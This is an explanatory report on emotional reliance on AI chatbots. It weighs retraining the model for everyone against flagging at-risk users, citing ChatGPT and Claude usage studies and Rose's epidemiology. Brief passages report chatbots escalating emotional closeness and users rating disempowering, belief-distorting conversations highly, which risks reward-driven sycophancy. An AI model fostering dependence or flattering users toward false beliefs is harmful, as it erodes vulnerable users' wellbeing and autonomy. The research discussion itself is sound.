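# Emotional reliance on AI assistants: change the model for everyone or only for flagged users?

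## The question and the two strategies

Emotional reliance on an AI assistant means turning to it for emotional support or attachment in a way that displaces relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Few users seem to be in that position. About 0.15% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment, according to OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A company that wants to help those people can change how its model behaves with every user, or it can try to find the people at risk and change the model's behaviour only for them. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have debated the same choice since the 1980s.

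Ines and Colin are invented users of the same assistant. Ines opens it about once a month, usually after a bad day at work, complains about her manager for twenty minutes and then goes to dinner with her sister. Colin started using it after his divorce and now talks to it for three or four hours most nights, and he has stopped answering his friends' messages. The developer could make the assistant cooler towards everybody, which may leave Colin better off but would take away something Ines liked that did her no harm. Or it could leave the assistant as it is and try to pick Colin out from hundreds of millions of accounts, in which case it will sometimes flag Ines by mistake.

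### What counts as emotional reliance

The term "emotional reliance" dates from at least 2024. AllSides (2024) reported that OpenAI used it in a warning after seeing users form emotional relationships with GPT-4o, a model that could speak aloud, during testing. By October 2025 the company had a working definition. Its internal guide distinguishes healthy engagement from patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the model that harms the user's relationships or wellbeing or interferes with their obligations. The definition depends mainly on whether the attachment displaces other parts of the user's life. That pattern doesn't describe Ines, who brings real feelings to her assistant but doesn't neglect anything else because of it.

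Psychologists make a similar distinction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. Use becomes problematic when people lose control over it, neglect other priorities for it or continue despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, which is a good reason to prefer the weaker word "reliance".

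Researchers have not agreed on terms, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used interchangeably. They sorted the work into compulsive use, delegating one's thinking to AI, and emotional dependence. This report is about emotional reliance, so it does not cover problems such as a student no longer being able to write an essay without a chatbot. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define emotional dependence much more strictly, as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits such as self-deception. They then cite OpenAI's 0.15% figure as evidence of it, although that figure counts possible signs of heightened attachment, a considerably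 looser criterion.

Heavy use is also distinct from emotional reliance. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that very high usage correlated with more self-reported signs of dependence, but many people use an assistant all day because they write software. Questionnaires for dependence therefore measure something other than hours. For example, the scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) covers whether people would feel sad and anxious about losing the connection, and whether the AI "plays an indispensable role in my emotional life".

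In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. At an average level of human contact, these users scored about 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than non-users. Among the users, though, each extra point of emotional dependence was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people used the AI. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show which came first, and lonelier people may become more dependent. Still, two people who use AI for the same number of hours can differ greatly in dependence and loneliness, and a rule that only counts hours will treat them alike.

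Acute crisis also needs its own category. OpenAI estimates how common signs of psychosis or mania and signs of suicidal planning are separately from emotional reliance, though it notes that one person can show several of these at once. A person planning suicide may need help within the hour. Colin's trouble has built up over months and consists mostly of things that have stopped happening, so a crisis line number does little for him.

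### What a developer can change

A developer can adjust at least six things, and nearly all of them in both ways.

| What can change | For everyone | For one person |
|---|---|---|
| The model's warmth and its claims about itself | Training sets a default tone and rules out, say, professions of love | Account-level instructions, or a switch to another model, alter the tone |
| Encouragement of other relationships | The model supports friendships whenever they come up | The model raises the subject more often with flagged users |
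| Memory | The developer limits what any assistant keeps between conversations | The user or the developer switches memory off for one account |
| Reminders to take breaks | A notice appears after a set time, whoever is typing | Some accounts get earlier or more frequent notices |
| Access | Age limits or daily caps apply to all | One account gets a cap or a suspension |
| Who receives an alert | Every adult gets the option of naming a contact | The alert itself concerns one person |

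OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already does some of this sorting for warmth. It sets out how the company intends its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. A section headed "Respect real-world ties" sits at the highest level, which neither users nor outside developers can override. It bars the model from any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human ones, and from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative. In one example, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. The approved reply offers to talk and asks what would help most, while in the rejected reply the model wishes it could hold the user and calls them special. The model can therefore be warm without claiming a bond with the user. One level down, OpenAI allows rules to vary with user characteristics such as age, and at the lowest level a default can give way to context,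 including the user's history.

Writing such a rule does not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post on the company's approach, describes model behaviour as a mixture of explicit design decisions and how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. Developers therefore cannot set a model's warmth directly. To make it less warm for everyone, they have to retrain it and then measure the result.

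AllSides quotes OpenAI's remark that an assistant that stores and uses personal details makes for a compelling product and also creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". But a system that keeps nothing between conversations cannot detect that Colin has come back for the ninetieth night in a row.

Alerts are the most personal measure, and so far developers have used them only for emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult nominates another adult, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained staff review the case before any message goes to the contact. The message is short and includes no transcript. Parents can get a similar notice about acute distress on a teenager's linked account. Neither kind of alert covers a case like Colin's, in which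 a user has stopped seeing his friends.

### The two strategies and a case between them

A population-wide strategy changes a condition for everyone to lower risk a little across the whole range of users, from those with no emotional reliance on an assistant to those whose lives revolve around it. The obvious example is retraining the model's default behaviour, meaning how it responds when it has no reason to treat a user differently. The developer does not have to identify who is at risk, so the strategy can help people whom no test would have picked up. However, it also changes the assistant for the great majority of users, who were never going to come to harm.

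A high-risk strategy identifies the people most at risk and intervenes only with them. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) compares this approach with the other, and both names come from that literature. Because the intervention reaches few people, it can be stronger and fit them better. For example, a developer might cap Colin's late-night sessions but would be unlikely to do so for all its customers. Ines notices nothing if the developer has identified the right people, and the whole strategy depends on that.

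Some measures fall between the two strategies. A conversation-triggered response is trained into everyone's model but appears only when the current conversation contains certain signs. In an example OpenAI published, a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what other people give and not to replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This is a population-wide measure in how it works, since there is one model and no list of flagged users, but its reach is more like that of a high-risk measure, since most users will never see the reply.

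A user-level flag is a label or note attached to an account that changes how the system treats that person in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the nearest thing in ChatGPT, the "safety summary". This is a short factual note about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. As of May 2026, these notes covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, for which OpenAI had described only responses within a conversation.

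Suppose Ines and Colin both tell an assistant that it is easier to talk to than anyone they know. Ines means it as a passing remark, but Colin has come to rely on the assistant emotionally. A response triggered only by the current conversation treats them identically. Ines loses half a minute to a slightly earnest reply, while Colin gets the same reply from a model that will have no record of the exchange tomorrow. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, quotes participants whose reliance shows in a single remark or in a pattern over time. One felt sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", which is a sign of reliance in itself. Another kept returning with different personal difficulties, and the sign there is largely the repetition, which a single conversation may not reveal. A flag could record that repetition,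 but a mistaken flag would also persist, and would still apply to Ines when she asked about something unrelated, such as her tax return.

### How well a test finds people

Any high-risk strategy needs a test, such as a questionnaire, a count of hours or an automated classifier that reads conversations. Conversation-triggered responses need one too, though it may be implicit in the model's training. Epidemiologists describe such tests with four measures.

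*Prevalence* is the share of a population that has the condition in a given period. It does not depend on the test. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, so a test with low sensitivity misses many people like Colin. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged. A test with low specificity wrongly flags many people like Ines, and each of these errors is a false positive. For a given test, sensitivity and specificity usually trade off, so a developer who makes the test quicker to flag people will find more people like Colin but also wrongly flag more people like Ines.

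*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who actually have the condition. It is the measure that matters to someone deciding what to do about a flagged account, and it depends heavily on prevalence. When a condition is rare, even a test that seldom errs can produce many false positives, because so many people don't have the condition. OpenAI makes this point about its own detection of sensitive conversations, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same test has a higher positive predictive value in a group where the condition is more common, which is one argument for looking only among heavy users. However, this would miss anyone whose reliance does not show up as hours of use.

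A classifier can also be accurate enough to measure patterns across many users but not to flag individuals, because errors that roughly cancel out in an average still leave some people mislabeled. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or dependence. They treated the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as a precise description of individual interactions.

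The test is also hard to check because there is no objective measure of emotional reliance to compare it against. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular model replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Deciding from chat logs whether a stranger has let his friendships lapse is presumably harder than judging a reply that can be read in full.

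### What the choice turns on

Much of the disagreement over which strategy to use is about facts, such as how concentrated the harm is. If nearly all of it falls on a tiny group, a developer that finds the group can prevent most of it. If many more people are each harmed a little, targeting the extreme cases leaves most of the harm in place, however accurately the developer identifies them.

It also matters whether the heaviest users cut back when average use falls. A less warm default might reduce everyone's late-night conversations, including Colin's. It might equally put off casual users but leave Colin's use unchanged, or send him to a companion app with fewer safeguards. Average use would fall in either case, so a developer that tracked only the average could not tell which had happened.

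Another question is how well anyone can identify the people at risk, in the terms just described, and whether they can do it early enough for the intervention to help.

The last consideration is how each measure affects people who did not need it. Flagging subjects them to intrusive monitoring, and those flagged by mistake are then treated oddly. Changing everyone's model may do the most harm to people with few human ties. In Guangzhou, Chen and colleagues found that the gap in loneliness between companionship users and non-users was largest in this group. It was about 1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connectedness and 0.7 at the upper. If some of that gap reflects a real benefit, these people would lose the most from a colder assistant.

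## How concentrated emotional reliance is among ChatGPT and Claude users

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% suggests that emotional reliance is rare, but it doesn't show whether the signs are concentrated in a few people or spread thinly across many. Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, investigated this by analysing ordinary ChatGPT use and running a randomised trial. The analysis covered people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, using Advanced Voice Mode, because the team expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing.

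### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

A language model, not a human, read the conversations and answered up to 25 questions about each one. Five questions were broad, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. The model answered narrower questions only if it had answered yes to a related broad one. These included whether the user preferred the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, and whether the chatbot had used a pet name. This produced roughly 36 million classifications across more than 3 million conversations.

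These classifiers detect what the researchers call "affective cues", which are much weaker evidence than we would need to show emotional reliance. One classifier detects users sharing personal problems, so Ines would probably trigger it every time she complained about her manager. Others apply only to the assistant's messages, so an affectionate model can trigger them even when the user shows no affection.

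The researchers classed anyone whose voice messages put them in the top 1,000 users on any day as a heavy user from then on, and compared this group with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. The researchers then took the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English and ranked them, for each classifier, by the share of their conversations that triggered it. For most classifiers, most people had rates that were low or close to zero, for instance under 1%. Only the tenth of people with the highest rates triggered a classifier in a substantial share of their conversations, and a few of them did so in more than half.

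That is a tenth of an already unusual group, so the result doesn't mean that 10% of ChatGPT users regularly hold emotional conversations. It does suggest that heavy use alone is a poor test, since most heavy users show hardly any cues. The researchers also ranked users separately for each classifier, so the tenth who most often sought support and the tenth who most often said they preferred the chatbot to people may overlap almost completely or only a little. If they overlap only a little, well over a tenth of the group frequently shows at least one cue.

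The survey showed much smaller differences. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority in either group held these views. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users, because it was optional and appeared only on the web, while voice mode had started on phones. Among the about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect a feeling people would acknowledge.

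The researchers also followed heavy users over three months. For each user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing each cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's were rising. People had entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some of them would probably have calmed down afterwards whatever the model did. The researchers also knew nothing about users' lives outside ChatGPT. Colin's line would have risen after his divorce, but they couldn't have told how much of the rise was due to the divorce and how much to the assistant.

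### The 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the accompanying trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The team randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, each combining one of three versions of the chatbot with one of three kinds of topic. One version used text, another spoke in a neutral voice and was instructed to be formal and emotionally restrained, and the third spoke in an engaging voice and was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Some participants got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped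 modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

For a given amount of use, both voice groups finished less lonely and less dependent than the text group, and the engaging-voice group finished least dependent. The differences were small. People with the engaging voice also talked for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If longer use raises dependence, holding time constant hides part of the engaging voice's effect.

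The trial gives little support to the idea that a cooler assistant is safer. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, the neutral voice was associated with less human contact and more problematic use than text was. The researchers' classifiers also rated text the most empathetic of the three versions, labeling about 47% of its messages empathetic, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Participants who started out highly dependent ended with lower dependence if they used the engaging voice than if they typed.

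The results by usage time look more like the pattern in the voice data. Most participants spent roughly the required five minutes, and a few spent far more. When Phang and colleagues split the participants into tenths by total time, the highest tenths had significant decreases in contact with other people and significant increases in dependence and problematic use. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Among people who could choose their topics, small talk made up a larger share of conversations as usage rose.

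The trial can't show that long hours cause dependence, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Suppose a participant's relationship ended in the second week. She might then have talked to the chatbot more, seen less of the friends she had shared with her partner, and scored higher on dependence at the end, without the extra minutes having caused any of it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people scored early in the study, which accounts for existing differences but can't remove the effect of a later event like the breakup.

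Causation may also run the other way, since people who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), a meta-analysis of 21 papers found a positive association between chatbot use and loneliness. In the trial, the correlation between usage time and change in social contact was −0.22, so differences in usage time account for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

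To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomise how long participants use the assistant, for example by capping some at ten minutes a day. If the late-night sessions are keeping someone like Colin from his friends, a cap could help him, but if he talks to the assistant because he has already lost touch with them, a cap would take away some comfort and leave him just as lonely.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the overall falls in loneliness and socialising could be due to the season. The team first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any change during that week. The average score at that point was low, about 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial did not observe what happens to people who talk for three or four hours a day, as Colin does.

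### OpenAI's estimate for all of ChatGPT

Unlike the two studies, OpenAI has published a prevalence for ChatGPT as a whole. In October 2025 it reported signs of attachment in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are difficult to detect and measure, and that because they are so rare, small differences in method can change the result a lot. It also expected its definitions to keep changing, so later figures might not be comparable. A rise from 0.15% to 0.3%, for example, could mean that twice as many people had become attached or that OpenAI had changed its definitions.

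The weekly figure doesn't establish whether the same 1.2 million people show the signs every week. If they do, a developer could in principle find them and attach a lasting flag to each account. But many of them may be having one bad week, with different people taking their place the next. Far more than 1.2 million people would then show the signs over a year, and lasting flags would soon be wrong for many of them. The flat and falling lines among heavy voice users hint at some turnover, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't show how much.

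### Attachment and dependency in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also used language models to analyse a slightly later sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold distorted beliefs, make moral judgements that are not their own, or take actions they would not have chosen. They also rated four conditions that might make this more likely, two of which are close to emotional reliance.

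| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The relationship is about tasks | The AI is one resource among many |
| Mild | The user enjoys the bond but keeps an independent sense of worth | The user checks in habitually or feels some discomfort without the AI |
| Moderate | A strong bond stands in for human relationships | The user struggles to function without the AI and is distressed when it is unavailable |
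| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | The user cannot function without the AI |

Among 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found moderate or severe attachment in 4,150 (about 0.28%) and moderate or severe dependency in 3,850 (about 0.26%). Severe attachment and severe dependency each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

These percentages look close to OpenAI's 0.15%, but they measure conversations rather than people. Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations to users, so someone who starts five new chats a night can be counted five times, while someone who has kept a single chat going for months is counted once. The dependency scale is also broader than emotional reliance. It covers people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and others who needed it for work or legal problems. Moderate attachment is the closer match because it requires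 the bond to replace human relationships.

The ratings are also rough. When the team compared the classifier with human raters, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because the two still count as agreeing if the person rates a conversation mild and the classifier rates it moderate. If mild attachment is much more common than moderate, as seems likely, even a modest error rate at that boundary would change the 0.28% figure considerably.

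The team also found that in the attached conversations, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Nearly all the attachment was to Claude itself rather than to invented characters. In the dependency group, most users had some human support with gaps in it, but about a quarter had none left or had rejected it. The users a colder assistant could hurt most may therefore also be the most likely to need one.

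Disempowerment potential was heavily concentrated in certain topics. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues did not break down attachment by topic, but they found that disempowerment potential was generally more common where attachment was stronger, so attachment probably clusters in personal topics too. A developer could therefore change the model's behaviour only in personal conversations. That would do little to spare Ines from the change, because all her conversations are personal.

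In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because they had come back to say they regretted it. But people who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average. Developers therefore can't rely on complaints to find the people at risk, and training a model on users' approval could make matters worse. But when the researchers tested one of the scoring models that developers use in such training, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

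In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential and the conditions around it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Either way, a developer should keep measuring prevalence rather than rely on a single estimate.

### A share of users, of messages or of harm

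"Concentrated" can mean at least three things, and the data support some better than others. Measured by number of users, OpenAI's estimate strongly supports concentration, because its system detected no sign of emotional reliance in more than 99.8% of weekly users.

The count of messages suggests that even someone like Colin may send mostly messages that look unremarkable on their own. Suppose all the messages with signs of attachment came from the 0.15% of users who show them. If those users sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would carry a sign. They probably send many more than average, and at ten times the average, only one in 50 would. A conversation-triggered response would therefore reach Colin only occasionally, and the model's default behaviour would govern nearly everything else he reads from the assistant.

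The choice of strategy depends mostly on how harm is divided between flagged users and everyone else, which none of these studies measured. As a hypothetical example, suppose 150 of 100,000 weekly users show signs of attachment, and each spends ten fewer hours a month with friends because of the assistant, for a total loss of 1,500 hours. If another 10,000 users each lose fifteen minutes a month, that adds 2,500 hours. The flagged users then account for less than two fifths of the total, although each loses forty times as much time as each of the others. Hours are an imperfect measure of harm, because ten hours a month may be all the time two friends spend together, whereas most people would never notice losing fifteen minutes.

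The closest available evidence on whether harm is concentrated is the trial's breakdown by usage time, where the significant changes appeared in the highest tenths. But each tenth contained only about 98 people, so a small worsening among ordinary users would be very hard to detect. A developer would need to know about even a small worsening if it affected hundreds of millions of people. There is therefore fairly good evidence that signs of attachment are concentrated, but only weak evidence that harm is concentrated to the same degree.

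### The dispute over measuring dependence

Some psychologists doubt that the condition exists in the form researchers are trying to count. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" because they see too little evidence of real harm or impaired functioning. A review of 12 studies led by Impram and Szabo also did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

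The opposing case relies largely on people's own accounts. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of online posts by people who felt hooked on chatbots. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot or felt anxious when they tried to quit, and some reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. One described chest pain when not chatting. These posts are good evidence that some people are badly affected, but they can't show how many, because people who feel fine have no reason to post.

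Better questionnaires would help, because most existing ones were adapted from other subjects. The scoping review on mental health harms found that researchers either adapt scales for smartphone or social media addiction or write their own, some of which may not separate emotional dependence from needing the tool to get things done. The dependence scale in the 28-day trial was originally about human partners and covers feelings and behaviors such as intense longing and self-deception. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies on AI dependence and related ideas, rating 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan did the grading alone, so another reader might grade the studies differently.

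*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, describes a newer 15-item questionnaire that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It scores emotional closeness to an AI separately from using the AI in place of human contact. Someone who scored high on closeness but low on substitution would not be emotionally reliant under the definition used here. The editorial also proposes studying whether people can adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, though so far this is only a hypothesis.

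Estimates of reliance vary widely with the measure used. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on AI, a share some 170 times OpenAI's 0.15%. Yet when the same 74 people filled in existing dependence scales, including the two from the 28-day trial, they mostly disagreed with the items. Either the scales miss something or people use the word "dependent" more loosely than psychologists do.

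Their testimonies suggest that much of their reliance was practical. Most wrote about schoolwork, decisions and saving time, and only five said they used chatbots for companionship. But practical and emotional reliance overlapped. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and another turned to AI when nobody else was available. Of the 15 design features the researchers asked about, how far the chatbot validated participants' thoughts and feelings was the only one that clearly separated the two groups.

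The study is also relevant to which usage measures a developer should track. Participants who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and were more likely to say that their use had increased a lot. Milton and colleagues found no large difference in session length, but they counted only large differences, so there could have been a moderate one. Their participants' dependence was also mostly practical, so the pattern may not hold for emotional reliance. If it does, a reminder after two hours of continuous talk would reach Colin but miss someone who opens the assistant for five minutes at a time, fifteen times a day, up from twice a day last spring.

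## Blood pressure: the case for treating everyone and its limits

Geoffrey Rose, the British epidemiologist who drew the distinction between the two strategies, worked mainly on heart disease. Doctors of his time treated only patients whose blood pressure or cholesterol was above a cut-off. In papers of 1981 and 1985 and a 1992 book, *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, Rose argued that this would prevent fairly little heart disease, because most of it occurred in people below the cut-off, and that lowering everyone's blood pressure slightly could prevent more. Whether the same holds for emotional reliance depends on a few assumptions, most of which are easiest to explain with numbers.

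### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose asked separately why a particular person falls ill and why one population has a higher rate of new cases than another. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) restates his conclusion that the two questions can have different answers. Rose's example was a country where everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find no difference in smoking, and would probably decide that the disease was genetic. They would have to look at a country where people smoked less to discover their mistake.

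People who use the same assistant likewise all get the same default behaviour, so comparing Colin with Ines can reveal the role of his divorce or her sister, but not of the model's warmth. The divorce may well explain why Colin became reliant and Ines didn't, but the warmth could still explain why, say, a million people are reliant instead of half a million. A developer that only compares its own users with each other will therefore tend to attribute reliance to their circumstances. To measure the effect of the default, it has to compare versions of the model, as Fang and colleagues did when they randomised the chatbot's voice.

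Dockweiler and colleagues have a similar worry about health apps that tailor advice to each user. Such an app can't change a poor neighbourhood, so it can only treat the neighbourhood as part of the user's risk profile. A user-level flag has the same bias, because it records that Colin is at risk but not what the assistant contributed.

### Comparing whole populations

Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared 52 populations in 32 countries. They found a correlation of 0.85 between a population's average blood pressure and its share of adults with hypertension, defined as a reading of at least 140 mm Hg. The correlation was 0.94 between average body mass index and obesity, and 0.97 between average alcohol intake and heavy drinking. They concluded that distributions shift as a whole, so a population with a higher average also has more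 people with high values.

In *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* (1993), Rose extended the claim to psychiatry. Regional average scores on a British questionnaire about psychological distress correlated at 0.92 with the share of people who scored as "cases". Dementia was about a third more common in New York than in London, and Rose attributed this to lower cognitive performance across the whole New York distribution. He quoted George Pickering, an authority on blood pressure, who complained that medicine "can count up to two but not beyond". Rose thought doctors asked too often whether a patient had a condition and too seldom how much of it the patient had.

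These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. People with the highest values are included in the average, so the two figures would be somewhat correlated even if heavy drinking were unrelated to how much everyone else drank. Comparing countries also can't show what happens to the people with the highest values when one country lowers its average.

Changes over time are more informative. Zhou, Bentham and colleagues (2018), in *Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends*, pooled measurements from 88.6 million people between 1985 and 2016. They modelled how common raised blood pressure would be at each average level, then estimated how much of the change over the period was due to the average and how much to the shape of the distribution. In most groups where raised blood pressure became less common, the falling average accounted for at least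 60% of the decline. Where it became more common, the rising average accounted for the whole increase.

The exceptions included men in sub-Saharan Africa, whose average blood pressure rose while raised blood pressure became slightly less common. Drug treatment would produce that pattern, because it lowers the highest readings and barely affects the average. Zhou and colleagues could not establish what had lowered the averages elsewhere. In rich countries, blood pressure fell even though people were getting heavier. So a whole population's blood pressure does shift, but a health ministry may not know how to shift it. An AI developer is better off because it can retrain its model and measure what changes.

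### How many cases come from the low-risk majority

Rose's best-known argument is that a large number of people at small risk often produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant, and 1% of them have a 20% chance of becoming emotionally reliant within a year, while everyone else has a 0.5% chance. The 1,000 high-risk people would account for 200 cases and the other 99,000 for 495, or about 71% of the total. Even a developer that found and fully protected every high-risk user would fail to prevent most of the cases.

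If the majority's risk is only 0.05%, that group accounts for about 50 cases, or 20% of the total, and the high-risk strategy could in principle prevent the other 80%.

The high-risk group produces most of the cases only when the ratio of its risk to everyone else's exceeds the ratio of the group sizes. Here there are 99 low-risk users for every high-risk one. In the first example, high-risk users face 40 times the risk of the others, so the majority produces more cases. In the second, they face 400 times the risk, so the high-risk group produces more. In general, if a share *p* of people has *R* times the risk of everyone else, that group produces *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*) of the cases, which is more than half only when *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*. Likewise, in *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, the choice of strategy depends on the disease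 and on how its risk factors are distributed.

If a group makes up 0.15% of users, the remaining users outnumber it by about 666 to 1. Even if everyone in the group became reliant, the rest would produce more cases once their own risk passed roughly 0.15%. This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI counted people who already show signs of attachment, while Rose's calculation concerns people who may develop a condition later. Next year's cases will include people like Colin a month before his divorce, when nothing in his account would have flagged him.

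A measure for high-risk users can prevent more cases than one for everyone, even when most cases occur among other users. In the first example, a new default that lowers everyone's risk by 10% prevents about 70 of the 695 cases, while a measure that halves the risk of the 1,000 high-risk users prevents 100. If the developer's test finds only half of those users, the measure prevents 50, fewer than the new default. The high-risk strategy can prevent at most 29% of cases in this example, and how close a developer gets to that limit depends on the test and the treatment.

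Counting cases leaves out milder problems. Rose estimated from an American survey that up to three-quarters of the social disability connected with depression might arise in people who scored below the threshold for a case.

### Lowering the whole curve

Rose's other calculation concerns quantities that everyone has to some degree, such as blood pressure. Suppose scores on a scale of emotional reliance follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the average counts as a case. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of people score within one of the average.) Then 2.28% of people are cases. If everyone's score falls by a tenth of a standard deviation, which most people would hardly notice, the share of cases drops by about a fifth, to 1.79%.

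| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the original average | Share above it before | Share above it after | Fall in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.87% | 13.57% | 14% |
| 2.00 | 2.28% | 1.79% | 21% |
| 2.97 | 0.15% | 0.11% | 28% |

The proportional fall is larger for rarer conditions because a bell curve thins out so quickly that most people past a high cut-off are only just past it. If the 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users with signs of attachment were the top of such a curve, the same small shift would reduce their number by roughly 340,000.

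However, only the people who were just over the threshold stop being cases. Colin is far beyond it, so he improves by a tenth of a standard deviation and is still a case.

The bell curve also describes assistant use poorly. Even most of the heavy voice-mode users had rates of emotional cues close to zero, and a rate of zero can't fall. It may be more realistic to assume that everyone's emotional use falls by the same proportion, say a tenth. The same calculation then works if the logarithms of use follow a bell curve. But a proportional fall assumes that someone who talks for four hours a night gives up 24 minutes as readily as someone who talks for ten minutes gives up one, and researchers have long disputed the equivalent assumption about heavy drinkers.

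### When the extreme group has its own cause

The calculation greatly overstates the benefit if most people at the top have a separate problem and are not the tail of the general distribution. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 users follow a bell curve, while the other 1,000 have a problem that puts their average five standard deviations higher, with the same spread. At a cut-off of three standard deviations, about 134 of the majority and 977 of the separate group count as cases. Lowering the majority by a tenth of a standard deviation removes about 38 of these 1,111 cases, or 3%. If all the users followed the majority's curve, the same shift would remove 28% of cases.

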